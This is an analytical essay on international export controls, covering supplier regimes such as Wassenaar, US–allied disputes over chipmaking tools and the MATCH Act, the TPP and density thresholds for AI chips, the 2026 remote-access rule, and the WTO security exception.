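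Wassenaar's members agree on a common list by consensus, as CoCom's did, but each member decides for itself which sales to license. If France refuses to license a listed machine tool for a certain buyer, Germany may still approve the same tool for that buyer. The list still has a wide effect because the EU bases its dual-use rules on it and the other regimes' lists, and many governments outside the regimes copy it. SIPRI points out that international law, including UN Security Council Resolution 1540, obliges states to regulate this trade. The regimes supply the technical detail that this general duty lacks.

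Supplier countries are slow to agree on controls. By CSIS's count, Wassenaar takes an average of three years to produce a new or revised control. By contrast, BIS issued its main chip controls in October 2022 and had expanded them twice by December 2024, 26 months later.

Russia has made agreement harder by vetoing new list entries in Wassenaar, the missile regime and the nuclear regime, all of which it belongs to. Since 2022, Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that Russia has used the exchange of information between members to gather intelligence.

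Russia is only part of the explanation for Wassenaar's decline. CSIS finds that the group's output dropped sharply after 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which told BIS to act quickly on emerging technologies, alone if necessary, and so gave the United States a faster route than Wassenaar. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, according to SIPRI. Expelling Russia, even if the consensus rule allowed it, would not restore American interest in the group.

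In 2024 a group of members bypassed the veto by adopting matching controls under their own laws, an approach CSIS calls "Wassenaar Minus One". They had first used Wassenaar to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductor technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), but could not get consensus. BIS's version, issued that September, let American companies ship most of the newly controlled items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Joining therefore gave a government easier trade with the United States, while it kept the power to license its own companies' exports.

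### Refusals, undercutting and the missile thresholds

Three other supplier regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975, the Australia Group (which covers chemical and biological weapons) from 1985, and the Missile Technology Control Regime from 1987. Like Wassenaar, they are informal and work by consensus, but they have done more to solve the problem that Toshiba's managers faced.

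Supplier countries rely on two procedures. Under denial notification, a member that refuses an export licence tells the others what it refused and to whom. Under the no-undercut rule, a member consults the government that refused the licence before approving essentially the same sale.

Suppose Australia refuses to license the export of a corrosion-resistant chemical reactor to a trading company that it suspects of supplying a nerve-agent programme, and notifies the other members of the Australia Group. A few months later, the company orders a nearly identical reactor from a German manufacturer. German officials find the notice and have to consult Australia before they approve the sale. Australia may have intelligence about the buyer that Germany lacks, or German officials may know that the reactor is going to a fertiliser plant. Germany can still approve the export after consulting, but the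 requirement gives the Australian manufacturer some protection against losing the order to a competitor.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has a weaker version of this rule. If a member approves a sale of the more sensitive dual-use items that another member has refused in the past three years, it must report the approval within 60 days, by which time the goods may have left.

The missile regime also has a numerical threshold that has lasted almost forty years. Its strictest controls apply to complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members have a strong presumption against exporting these to any destination, and decide case by case on smaller systems and most components. The payload is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and the range reflects the distances in the smaller regions where a nuclear-armed missile would matter. Because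 a missile can fly further with a lighter load, members consider the combinations of payload and range a system could achieve, not just the one its manufacturer advertises.

Manufacturers have designed products to stay below the threshold. Russia, for example, gives the export version of its Iskander missile a range of 280 kilometres. The threshold also covered large, slow surveillance drones, which its drafters had hardly considered. The United States could not persuade the other members to change the rule, so in 2020 it announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour more leniently. Even so, the basic numbers have stayed the same, probably because the weight of a simple warhead changes very little. No comparable physical fact determines how much computing power is dangerous, and governments have had to revise chip thresholds far more often.

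### Why allies disagree about chips

In early 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to control some of the chipmaking equipment that the United States already restricted. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, called this a milestone because the three governments had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the regimes, to address a problem specific to China. She attributed the agreement to persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and goodwill from cooperation over Russia. But Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control. For example, they did not bar their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

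Part of the difference is legal. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, no American partner has anything like the foreign direct product rule, so none can control its technology across several borders as the United States does. The EU's dual-use regulation leaves licensing decisions to member states. They can also control items outside the common list on public security grounds, as the Netherlands has done with lithography machines. European governments are reluctant to target a named country, and Japan's 2023 controls do not mention China. South Korean chipmakers have reduced exports of advanced chips to China to comply with American rules, but South Korea has passed no such controls itself. A Chinese factory may therefore still be able to buy a machine from Japan that it cannot buy from the United States.

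Companies also have a lot to lose. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of the revenue of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington has partly accepted this argument, and gave Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC waivers to supply their own factories in China with restricted equipment below the most advanced level. Like CoCom's exceptions, these waivers hold the coalition together by weakening the embargo.

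China can retaliate in ways that the Soviet Union could not. It has told South Korea that companies using Chinese rare earths will lose their supplies if they export equipment made with them to American military contractors. German opponents of a tougher policy mainly argue that China would retaliate. Japan's loss of rare-earth shipments in early 2026 probably strengthened that fear in other countries, although the restrictions had nothing to do with chips.

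Finally, allies object to American pressure itself. Washington has asked ASML to stop servicing machines it has already sold in China, a step that would break the company's contracts. Allied governments resisted American claims to control foreign-made goods long before the current lithography rules. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington dropped the measure within five months.

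Bargaining with each ally separately can also give the target country time to prepare. The United States announced its chip controls before its partners had decided on theirs, and Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile lithography machines, chemicals and other supplies. CoCom avoided this gap because its members decided on controls at the same time.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may now try to remove the remaining differences between countries' controls through the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Its supporters argue that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, and that China uses front companies to get round controls on individual buyers. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that backs the bill, wants prohibitions covering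 all of China instead.

The sponsor's April version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), set out how the United States would press allied supplier countries to adopt controls. Within 90 days of enactment, American agencies would identify "chokepoint" tools and the Chinese factories making advanced chips. In deciding which tools were chokepoints, they would consider whether China or another country of concern made a comparable tool in high volume. Diplomats would meanwhile ask the allied countries to control exports of those tools to all of China, and to require licences for selling to the listed factories or servicing their equipment.

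After 240 days, the agencies would either certify that every ally had complied or tell Congress which had not. The Commerce Department would then extend American controls to tools from the countries that had not complied. It could claim jurisdiction over the tools directly or restrict the American components inside them, such as the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego for its machines. The agencies could postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps to comply. They could lift the American controls for an ally that complied, but would have to reimpose them if it later weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

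The sponsors had already given allies more time, since the bill as introduced allowed them 150 days. A June version, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), also required the agencies to consult allies when choosing the tools. But under both versions, the United States would still control the exports of an ally that disagreed at the end.

European governments reject that principle. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls had no leakage, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip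 export control bill* (2026). That is unlikely to reassure the bill's supporters, who object less to smuggling from Europe than to sales that European law permits. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the ASML sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

The bill is close to passing. By July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version with support from both parties, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it. In early December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On the morning of 8 December, IO+ reported that a Democratic senator thought the measure might be delayed until 2027, and the Dutch trade minister was travelling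 to Washington to lobby against it.

Later that day, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill includes a version of the MATCH Act and that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiators had softened the measure. He said it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that suppliers may currently export to China.

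If the bill passes, it will also complicate the talks over the truce that ends on 10 January. The president can suspend a BIS rule as part of a deal with Beijing, as he did with the Affiliates Rule, but he would have much less freedom to suspend a restriction that Congress required.

### Smaller coalitions or the existing regimes

CSIS favours smaller coalitions of like-minded suppliers, with different groups for different technologies, because smaller coalitions can adopt and revise controls faster. The argument is strong for chipmaking tools, since a handful of countries make the most advanced ones and a list agreed by 42 states adds little. It is weaker for missile parts or chemical precursors, which buyers can get from many more countries.

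SIPRI wants to preserve the existing regimes. It observes that proposals to replace them have gained little support and that the regimes have kept working despite Russia's vetoes. It also fears that coercive controls will discredit the rest. This is hard to test, but the regimes depend on non-members choosing to copy their control lists, and non-members have little reason to copy a list that looks like one side's economic strategy.

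The 2024 controls suggest that governments can combine the Wassenaar process with national action. Members made proposals and discussed the technical details in Wassenaar, and the willing ones then adopted the controls themselves. This takes longer than acting alone, but it produces matching definitions and lets other countries join later. It depends on American engineers and licensing officials attending the meetings.

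SIPRI's suggestion that members review China's stalled applications is harder to carry out. China applied to the Australia Group, the missile regime and Wassenaar in the 2000s, but members worried about its proliferation record, and Beijing gradually lost interest. The Chinese government spoke well of the regimes in a white paper published at the end of 2025, but its mineral controls go far beyond their lists. Membership would not prohibit those controls, because members may control more than the lists require. It would also give China a veto. That would create a serious new risk of deadlock in the Australia Group, the only one of the four regimes without Russia, but would matter less in Wassenaar, where Russia already has a veto.

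China could instead commit to following the regimes' lists and guidelines without becoming a member. The missile regime and the Australia Group already accept such commitments from non-members, who get no vote. China may refuse to follow rules it had no part in writing, but the arrangement would test its stated support for the regimes with little downside for existing members.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands could borrow the no-undercut rule for chipmaking tools. If the United States refused a licence for a machine bound for a Chinese factory, Japan would consult it before letting a Japanese company sell an equivalent. The United States would also have to consult its partners before relaxing a control that they had adopted at its request. The April text of the MATCH Act deals at length with allies that weaken their controls, but it does not require the United States to consult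 its allies before weakening its own.

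## Performance thresholds for advanced chips

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have long shared a performance threshold for computers. In December 2005 they agreed on a new formula, adjusted peak performance, which BIS wrote into American law through *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). An exporter adds up the 64-bit calculations that all of a computer's processors can do each second, giving extra weight to processors that handle many numbers at once. The threshold began at 0.75 trillion weighted calculations a second. Members kept raising it as ordinary commercial machines caught up, and it reached 70 trillion in a December 2021 revision that BIS later adopted. Agreement was probably easier because the machines freed from control by each increase were already common.

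This formula is a poor guide to AI chips, which mostly calculate with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H20, for example, does about 1 trillion calculations a second at 64 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. When the United States decided to restrict AI chips in October 2022, it wrote its own formula rather than wait for Wassenaar. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the new controls by citing China's military modernisation. The new American threshold applies to a single chip, whereas the Wassenaar threshold applies to a whole computer.

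### From a datasheet to a legal line

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The basic operation in AI computing is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, which the industry counts as two operations. An exporter takes the most operations that the chip could theoretically do in a second, in trillions, and multiplies that by the length of the numbers in bits:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length**

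Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

The second measure is performance density, which takes account of the chip's size:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres**

These definitions date from October 2023. The 2022 version also multiplied operations by bits, but did not define an operation. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS agreed with companies' complaints that the industry had no consistent definition either. That rule also set the present limits in entry 3A090. A data-centre chip needs a licence for restricted destinations if it fits any row of this table.

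| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Datasheets give most of the figures, but they have to be read carefully. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, which assumes that the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros. The legal formula does not include this assumption, so it uses half the advertised figure.

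| Chip | Calculation | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 (2024) | 296 × 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

The A100 is just over the 4,800 line, and the H100 is more than three times over it. The H20 is 32 points short of 2,400, so the third row of limits does not apply. But it exceeds 1,600, so it has to stay below the density limit of 3.2 in the last row. It does because Nvidia made it from the full-size H100 chip with much of the circuitry disabled, and the idle circuitry still counts as area. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a chip smaller than 740 square millimetres, the H20 would have needed a licence.

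The density limits stop designers from avoiding the licence requirement by dividing a chip into a few smaller ones. Without these limits, a designer could divide an H100 into four chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, and sell them as a set. Each quarter would still have a density of 19.4, so it would need a licence under the second row. The designer would have to divide the H100 into ten to get each chip's TPP below 1,600.

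Entry 4A090 applies the same limits to computers and circuit boards. A computer falls under the entry if it contains even one controlled chip. A commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with only one such chip, but BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the chip controls by putting chips inside larger products. The entry covers only general-purpose computers, and BIS gave DNA sequencers and network security appliances as examples of machines it does not cover.

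Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall under 3A090 only if their TPP is at least 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### Four years of revisions

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-rate test mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

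Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its calculating speed unchanged, and sold the chip in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that BIS had overestimated how much of an obstacle slower connections would be. Manufacturers could also understate the speed or sell chips with speeds that customers could change later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

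In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added the density limits, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. A chip with total processing performance between 1,600 and 4,800 needs a licence only if its performance density is also high enough, so CSIS's description of the change as cutting the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 is too simple. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

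Her warning undermined the main advantage of a numerical limit, that a company can tell in advance what it may sell. Nvidia still designed the H20 to fit the new limits, but kept it strong in areas that TPP does not measure, above all memory. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes of data a second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. CSIS explains that AI processors often wait for data, so faster memory can matter more than faster arithmetic. This is especially true when a company is running a finished model for users.

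BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but only when it was sold separately, so Nvidia could still ship the H20, which has the memory built in. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. Neither the limits in 3A090 nor the H20's total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 had changed. By July the government had promised licences.

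In January 2026 the administration went much further by adding a second, higher threshold for deciding licence applications. BIS now considers exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, has a bandwidth of 6,000 and a TPP of about 20,900, only just below the limit. Officials appear to have set the thresholds to fit chips they had already chosen.

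Applicants must also meet conditions unrelated to the chip's performance. They must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence to send the same chip to China from a third country.

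A year earlier, Washington had stopped sales of a chip with less than a sixth of the H200's TPP. China's military uses for AI chips were hardly less worrying by January, but BIS gave a different reason for that month's conditions. It wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed American ones.

Some members of Congress want to make such reversals harder. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress 30 days to review and block licences for advanced chips going to China, much as it can with large arms sales.

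### What counts as significant computing

All these limits applied to chips that crossed a border. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that a Chinese company could instead send its data to a computer abroad. BIS replied in 2023 that it was concerned about this and was considering what to do.

The answer came in November 2026, with the remote-access rule. Its limit of 12 million units defines when a data centre's computing for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries is "significant" enough to require a licence. The units are aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of the individual chips added together. A data centre crosses that line when it provides such customers with its 758th H100:

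**758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656**

With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it takes 334 chips. Large AI data centres hold tens of thousands.

Only the computing for these customers counts towards the limit, not the whole data centre. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider keeping computing for Chinese customers separate from the rest. Sites count together if the operator has connected them to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres would apparently stay within the limit at every one. It would find it difficult to train one large model across these sites, but could easily divide the work of answering users' questions among them.

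The rule's stated purpose is to hinder companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced AI models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The limit only loosely fits that purpose. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million H800 hours. With 757 H100s, just under the limit, the same job would take about five months. Training a leading model today takes far more computing, so the limit obstructs the largest projects. But it would also apply to a Chinese bank that rents 800 H100s to detect fraud. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

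Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline risk losing access to future exports. The rule's other licence requirement covers chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. According to Stan, exporters must file monthly reports to use the rule's exemption for American companies, and the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or further licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

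The five countries' chips have the same TPP as everyone else's, so this part of the rule depends on how much Washington trusts each government and its companies. In July 2026, BIS had moved the United Arab Emirates in the opposite direction, into a group of countries with easier access to controlled goods.

The new licensing quickly affected trade. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite a South Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total, or roughly a million chips, have ended up in China. Part of their public evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records with China.

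Much of that gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first went. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, but the Malaysian and Indonesian figures work out at $350,000 to $450,000 a server, far too much for most ordinary ones. The trade data therefore make large-scale diversion plausible, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure rests on the firm's own data, which it sells to subscribers.

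Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. American export controls apply when chips leave the country, and the chips in this data centre would not leave.

### Why rivals do not share the line

In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would submit its chip controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement so that the other members could adopt them. Adoption could have given supplier countries a common threshold, but not one that China had accepted.

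Fixed thresholds become outdated as chips improve. A TPP of 4,800 was close to the best available in 2020, but the B200 now has more than seven times as much. Lower thresholds become outdated even faster. The 2022 rule created a minor entry, with much lighter restrictions, for chips that do at least 8 trillion operations a second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The main chip in that year's best iPhones did about 17 trillion. A year later BIS allowed exporters of such chips to use an existing licence exception for consumer devices.

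BIS told commenters that it meant to control "key gateway items" that China needed but could not make. Yet Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, two and a half times the American threshold. Huawei cannot make nearly as many chips as Nvidia, so controls on American chips still limit the total computing capacity China can build, though only indirectly, because the threshold applies to each chip.

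The TPP threshold is also easy to get round by using more chips. Seven H20s together have slightly more TPP than one H100. The substitution costs money because the seven chips need more electricity and more connections, and they lose some performance in coordination. It probably costs least when a company is running a model that depends heavily on fast memory, because each H20 already outperforms an H100 on such models.

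BIS could reduce these problems by measuring memory as well as arithmetic, counting chips in clusters and revising the thresholds every year. China would still have no reason to accept them, because they are set to preserve the United States' lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, and the January 2026 conditions follow the same reasoning.

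BIS would reply that the danger is real and that the lead is a way to contain it. One commenter argued that China's weapons mostly use older chips that the controls hardly affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but said that advanced chips were critical to hypersonic missiles and to the supercomputers that help design weapons. Both could be right, but one side sees this danger only in the other's chips. By contrast, the missile regime's payload limit refers to a warhead that would be dangerous on anyone's missile, and its members restrict their exports to every destination.

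### Fixed, indexed and use-based thresholds

A fixed threshold, such as the 4,800 TPP line, stays the same until a government changes it. Companies can check a chip against it with a simple calculation, and foreign officials can tell at once whether a new rule has moved it. Fixed thresholds suit technologies that change slowly, because frequent revisions remove much of that certainty. They also let companies design chips to stay just below the limit, but this weakness is limited because those chips lose some performance. The H20, for example, has 85 per cent less TPP than the H100. The A800 lost only connection speed, but that was because BIS chose the wrong thing to measure.

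An indexed threshold would move automatically with the technology. If the United States had controlled every chip with at least a third of the TPP of the best one on sale, the threshold would have been 1,664 when the A100 was the leading chip, 5,277 after the H100 replaced it and 12,000 after the B200. The A100 would have dropped out of the controls within about two years. Wassenaar's computer threshold has worked somewhat like this, although members decide on each increase. The January 2026 rule similarly indexes quantity, by tying China's share of each chip to American purchases.

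American security officials could object that an A100 can still be dangerous after Nvidia releases a better chip. It may even become more useful as developers find ways to train models with less computing, which would be a reason to lower the threshold while the index raises it. Beijing would object that a formula based on the American frontier keeps China permanently behind the United States. One company's product launches would also change the legal threshold, which gives that company an interest in how the formula works.

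A use-based threshold applies to what someone does with chips. The 2022 rule already had one for supercomputers in China. The remote-access rule is a partial one, because it depends mostly on who is using the chips and how many, not on what they are used for. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, came closer by controlling the weights of certain AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) if the training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

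Use is harder to observe than a chip's specifications. A commenter told BIS that a Chinese operator could quietly add equipment to a computer until it became a supercomputer, long after the exporter had checked it. Exemptions raise the same problem, because an operator could switch chips from recommending videos to training a model without moving any of them. A limit on training operations would also become outdated as developers learned to do more with fewer. To verify use, someone would have to inspect data centres or rely on hardware that reports its own activity, and either would require far more access than China or the United States now gives the other.

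For supplier countries, a fixed performance threshold that is revised regularly is probably still the best choice, because licensing officers can apply it and manufacturers can plan around it, though it offers a rival nothing in return. Only a limit on how chips are used could bind both sides equally. Such a limit could, for instance, require each government to supervise any AI training run above a certain size in its own territory, but neither side has proposed one for itself.

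The United States and China could agree on how to measure computing power much sooner than on a limit. The TPP formula works as well for a Huawei chip as for an Nvidia one, and China could use it in its own rules without accepting any American limit. Wassenaar's members agreed on a common formula for computers in 2005 and have argued about the threshold separately ever since.

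## When a control justifies retaliation

With a shared way of measuring chips, Beijing could tell when an American control had become stricter, but not whether the change was serious enough to justify retaliation. Neither government has published a retaliation threshold, so each has to infer the other's from official statements.

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) protested against two American measures in November 2026. After Washington sanctioned two Chinese companies over dealings with Cuba, the ministry reserved the right to take necessary measures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026). Ten days later, it promised countermeasures against the remote-access rule for AI chips should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access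 to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The second warning sounds stronger, but the ministry did not explain what would count as insisting, which could have meant enforcing the rule, extending it or simply leaving it in place.

### Limits that both sides can see

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate can still keep a war limited if both sides can see the limit and each knows that the other sees it. One of his examples was poison gas, which neither side used on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. A rule against all gas is clear, but a rule allowing some would leave each army to guess how much the other thought was allowed, where and against whom.

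A ban on a whole category of exports is easy for both sides to see. Suppose the United States and China each expected the other never to cut off parts for civilian airliners. If one of them announced a ban, both governments and every airline would know the same day that it had crossed the line. If they instead expected each other to license such parts "reasonably", an exporter that had waited four months for an answer could not tell whether officials were punishing its customer, checking the customer's background or short of staff. A third of the American technology companies in the CSIS survey reported waits of more than 300 days when dealing with their own government.

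Licensing officials can also tighten a control gradually, by asking for more documents or approving smaller quantities. Each step is too small to justify a response, so the target either puts up with all of them or reacts to one that looks trivial to everyone else. Washington's May 2025 guidance on Huawei chips caused such a reaction. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* explains that, for Beijing, even a small shift in American policy violated the spirit of the deal the two sides had just made. It adds that American trade negotiators may not have known the guidance was coming.

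The Busan truce supports Schelling's argument. Anyone can check that the published rules remain suspended, while the two governments still disagree about how freely China licenses rare earths.

A visible limit may still be set in the wrong place, because delays in licensing magnet exports can stop a car factory, while a complete ban on an unimportant product does little damage. Governments therefore also need a way to judge how wrong or harmful a measure is, and several bodies of law offer one.

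### What trade law forbids and excuses

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main treaty on trade in goods, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers it. Article XI bars members from restricting exports through quotas, licences or similar measures, but it allows export taxes. In 2012 the United States, the EU and Japan used this article to challenge Chinese export quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China defended the quotas as conservation measures, lost in 2014 and abolished them at the start of 2015.

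Most export controls would break Article XI if there were no security exception. Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in other goods that supply a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The treaty does not state who decides whether one of these conditions is met.

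A WTO panel first answered that question in 2019, in a case reproduced at length in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025). Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia invoked Article XXI instead of defending the restrictions in detail, and argued that the panel could only record the invocation.

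The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three situations limit a member's discretion, which they could not do if the member alone decided whether they existed. A panel must therefore decide for itself whether there is an emergency. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to military or public order interests.

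The panel found support in the records of the 1947 negotiations. The American delegate, whose government had drafted the exception, said that a general exemption for security interests "would permit anything under the sun".

Members have more freedom to decide what their security requires, but they must act in good faith. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2019) quotes the panel as saying that the measure must meet a "minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting the interest the member names. Russia passed this test and won. Saudi Arabia partly failed it a year later, when a panel accepted that its break with Qatar was an emergency but saw no plausible connection between the emergency and its failure to prosecute a company pirating Qatari sports broadcasts.

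In December 2022, a WTO panel ruled against a US requirement that importers label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese, which Washington had imposed citing Beijing's crackdown there. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, explain that the panel acknowledged the human rights concerns but found no emergency, partly because no WTO member had broken off diplomatic or economic relations with China or Hong Kong. They think the ruling sets a high threshold and doubt that better evidence would have changed the outcome.

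By that standard, the United States could hardly call its rivalry with China an emergency. It would do better to argue that AI chips supply a military establishment. A panel would readily accept this for a sale to a weapons laboratory, but it might ask how a sale to an online shop is connected to the Chinese army. The United States would answer that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military technology, so a chip sold to one sector can serve the other. It would have had no comparable defence for its 2025 restrictions on ethane.

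China brought its own case, DS615, against the American chip controls on 12 December 2022. It claimed breaches of Article XI and of rules on equal treatment and transparency, among others, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. In January 2026 the page still listed the case as pending, with no step after February 2023. China could have asked for a panel once 60 days of consultations had failed.

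Beijing may have seen little to gain from a panel. The losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States blocks every appointment, so an appeal suspends the ruling indefinitely. On 24 February 2026 Washington blocked appointments for the 95th time and appealed a new ruling on its tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *WTO: In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body*). It had already appealed the Hong Kong ruling. A Chinese victory would also have given other countries a precedent to use against China's mineral controls.

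The United States maintains that no panel may review a security measure. USTR (2025) told other WTO members that only a government can judge what its essential security requires. In March the United States asked them, in *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), to adopt this reading of Article XXI formally, so that a panel would do no more than "note the invocation". Adoption would need the support of three-quarters of the members, and it would protect China's rare-earth controls from review as fully as American chip controls.

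When the Biden administration made a similar request in December 2024, it also made the more useful proposal that a country that lost trade because of a security measure could bring a "non-violation" claim. In such a claim, the country argues that even a lawful measure has deprived it of benefits it was entitled to expect. The WTO would help define an appropriate "rebalancing" without judging anyone's security claims. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports this, since its March proposal doesn't mention it. Rebalancing would give the target country a remedy and limit that remedy, whereas the American position without rebalancing does neither.

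### A prior wrong and a proportionate reply

Under general international law, a state that has suffered a wrong may temporarily break one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the accepted conditions in 2001:

- The other state must have committed an internationally wrongful act.
- The purpose must be to make that state comply with its obligations, and the response should be reversible as far as possible.
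- The response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights are at stake.
- The injured state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. It may act sooner if it urgently needs to preserve its rights.

A 1978 dispute over air routes shows how loosely judges apply the proportionality condition. France had stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on flights to Paris. The United States responded with an order barring Air France's flights between Los Angeles and Paris. The two governments went to arbitration, and the tribunal held that it could judge proportionality only approximately. It considered the importance of the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, and concluded that the American order was not clearly disproportionate.

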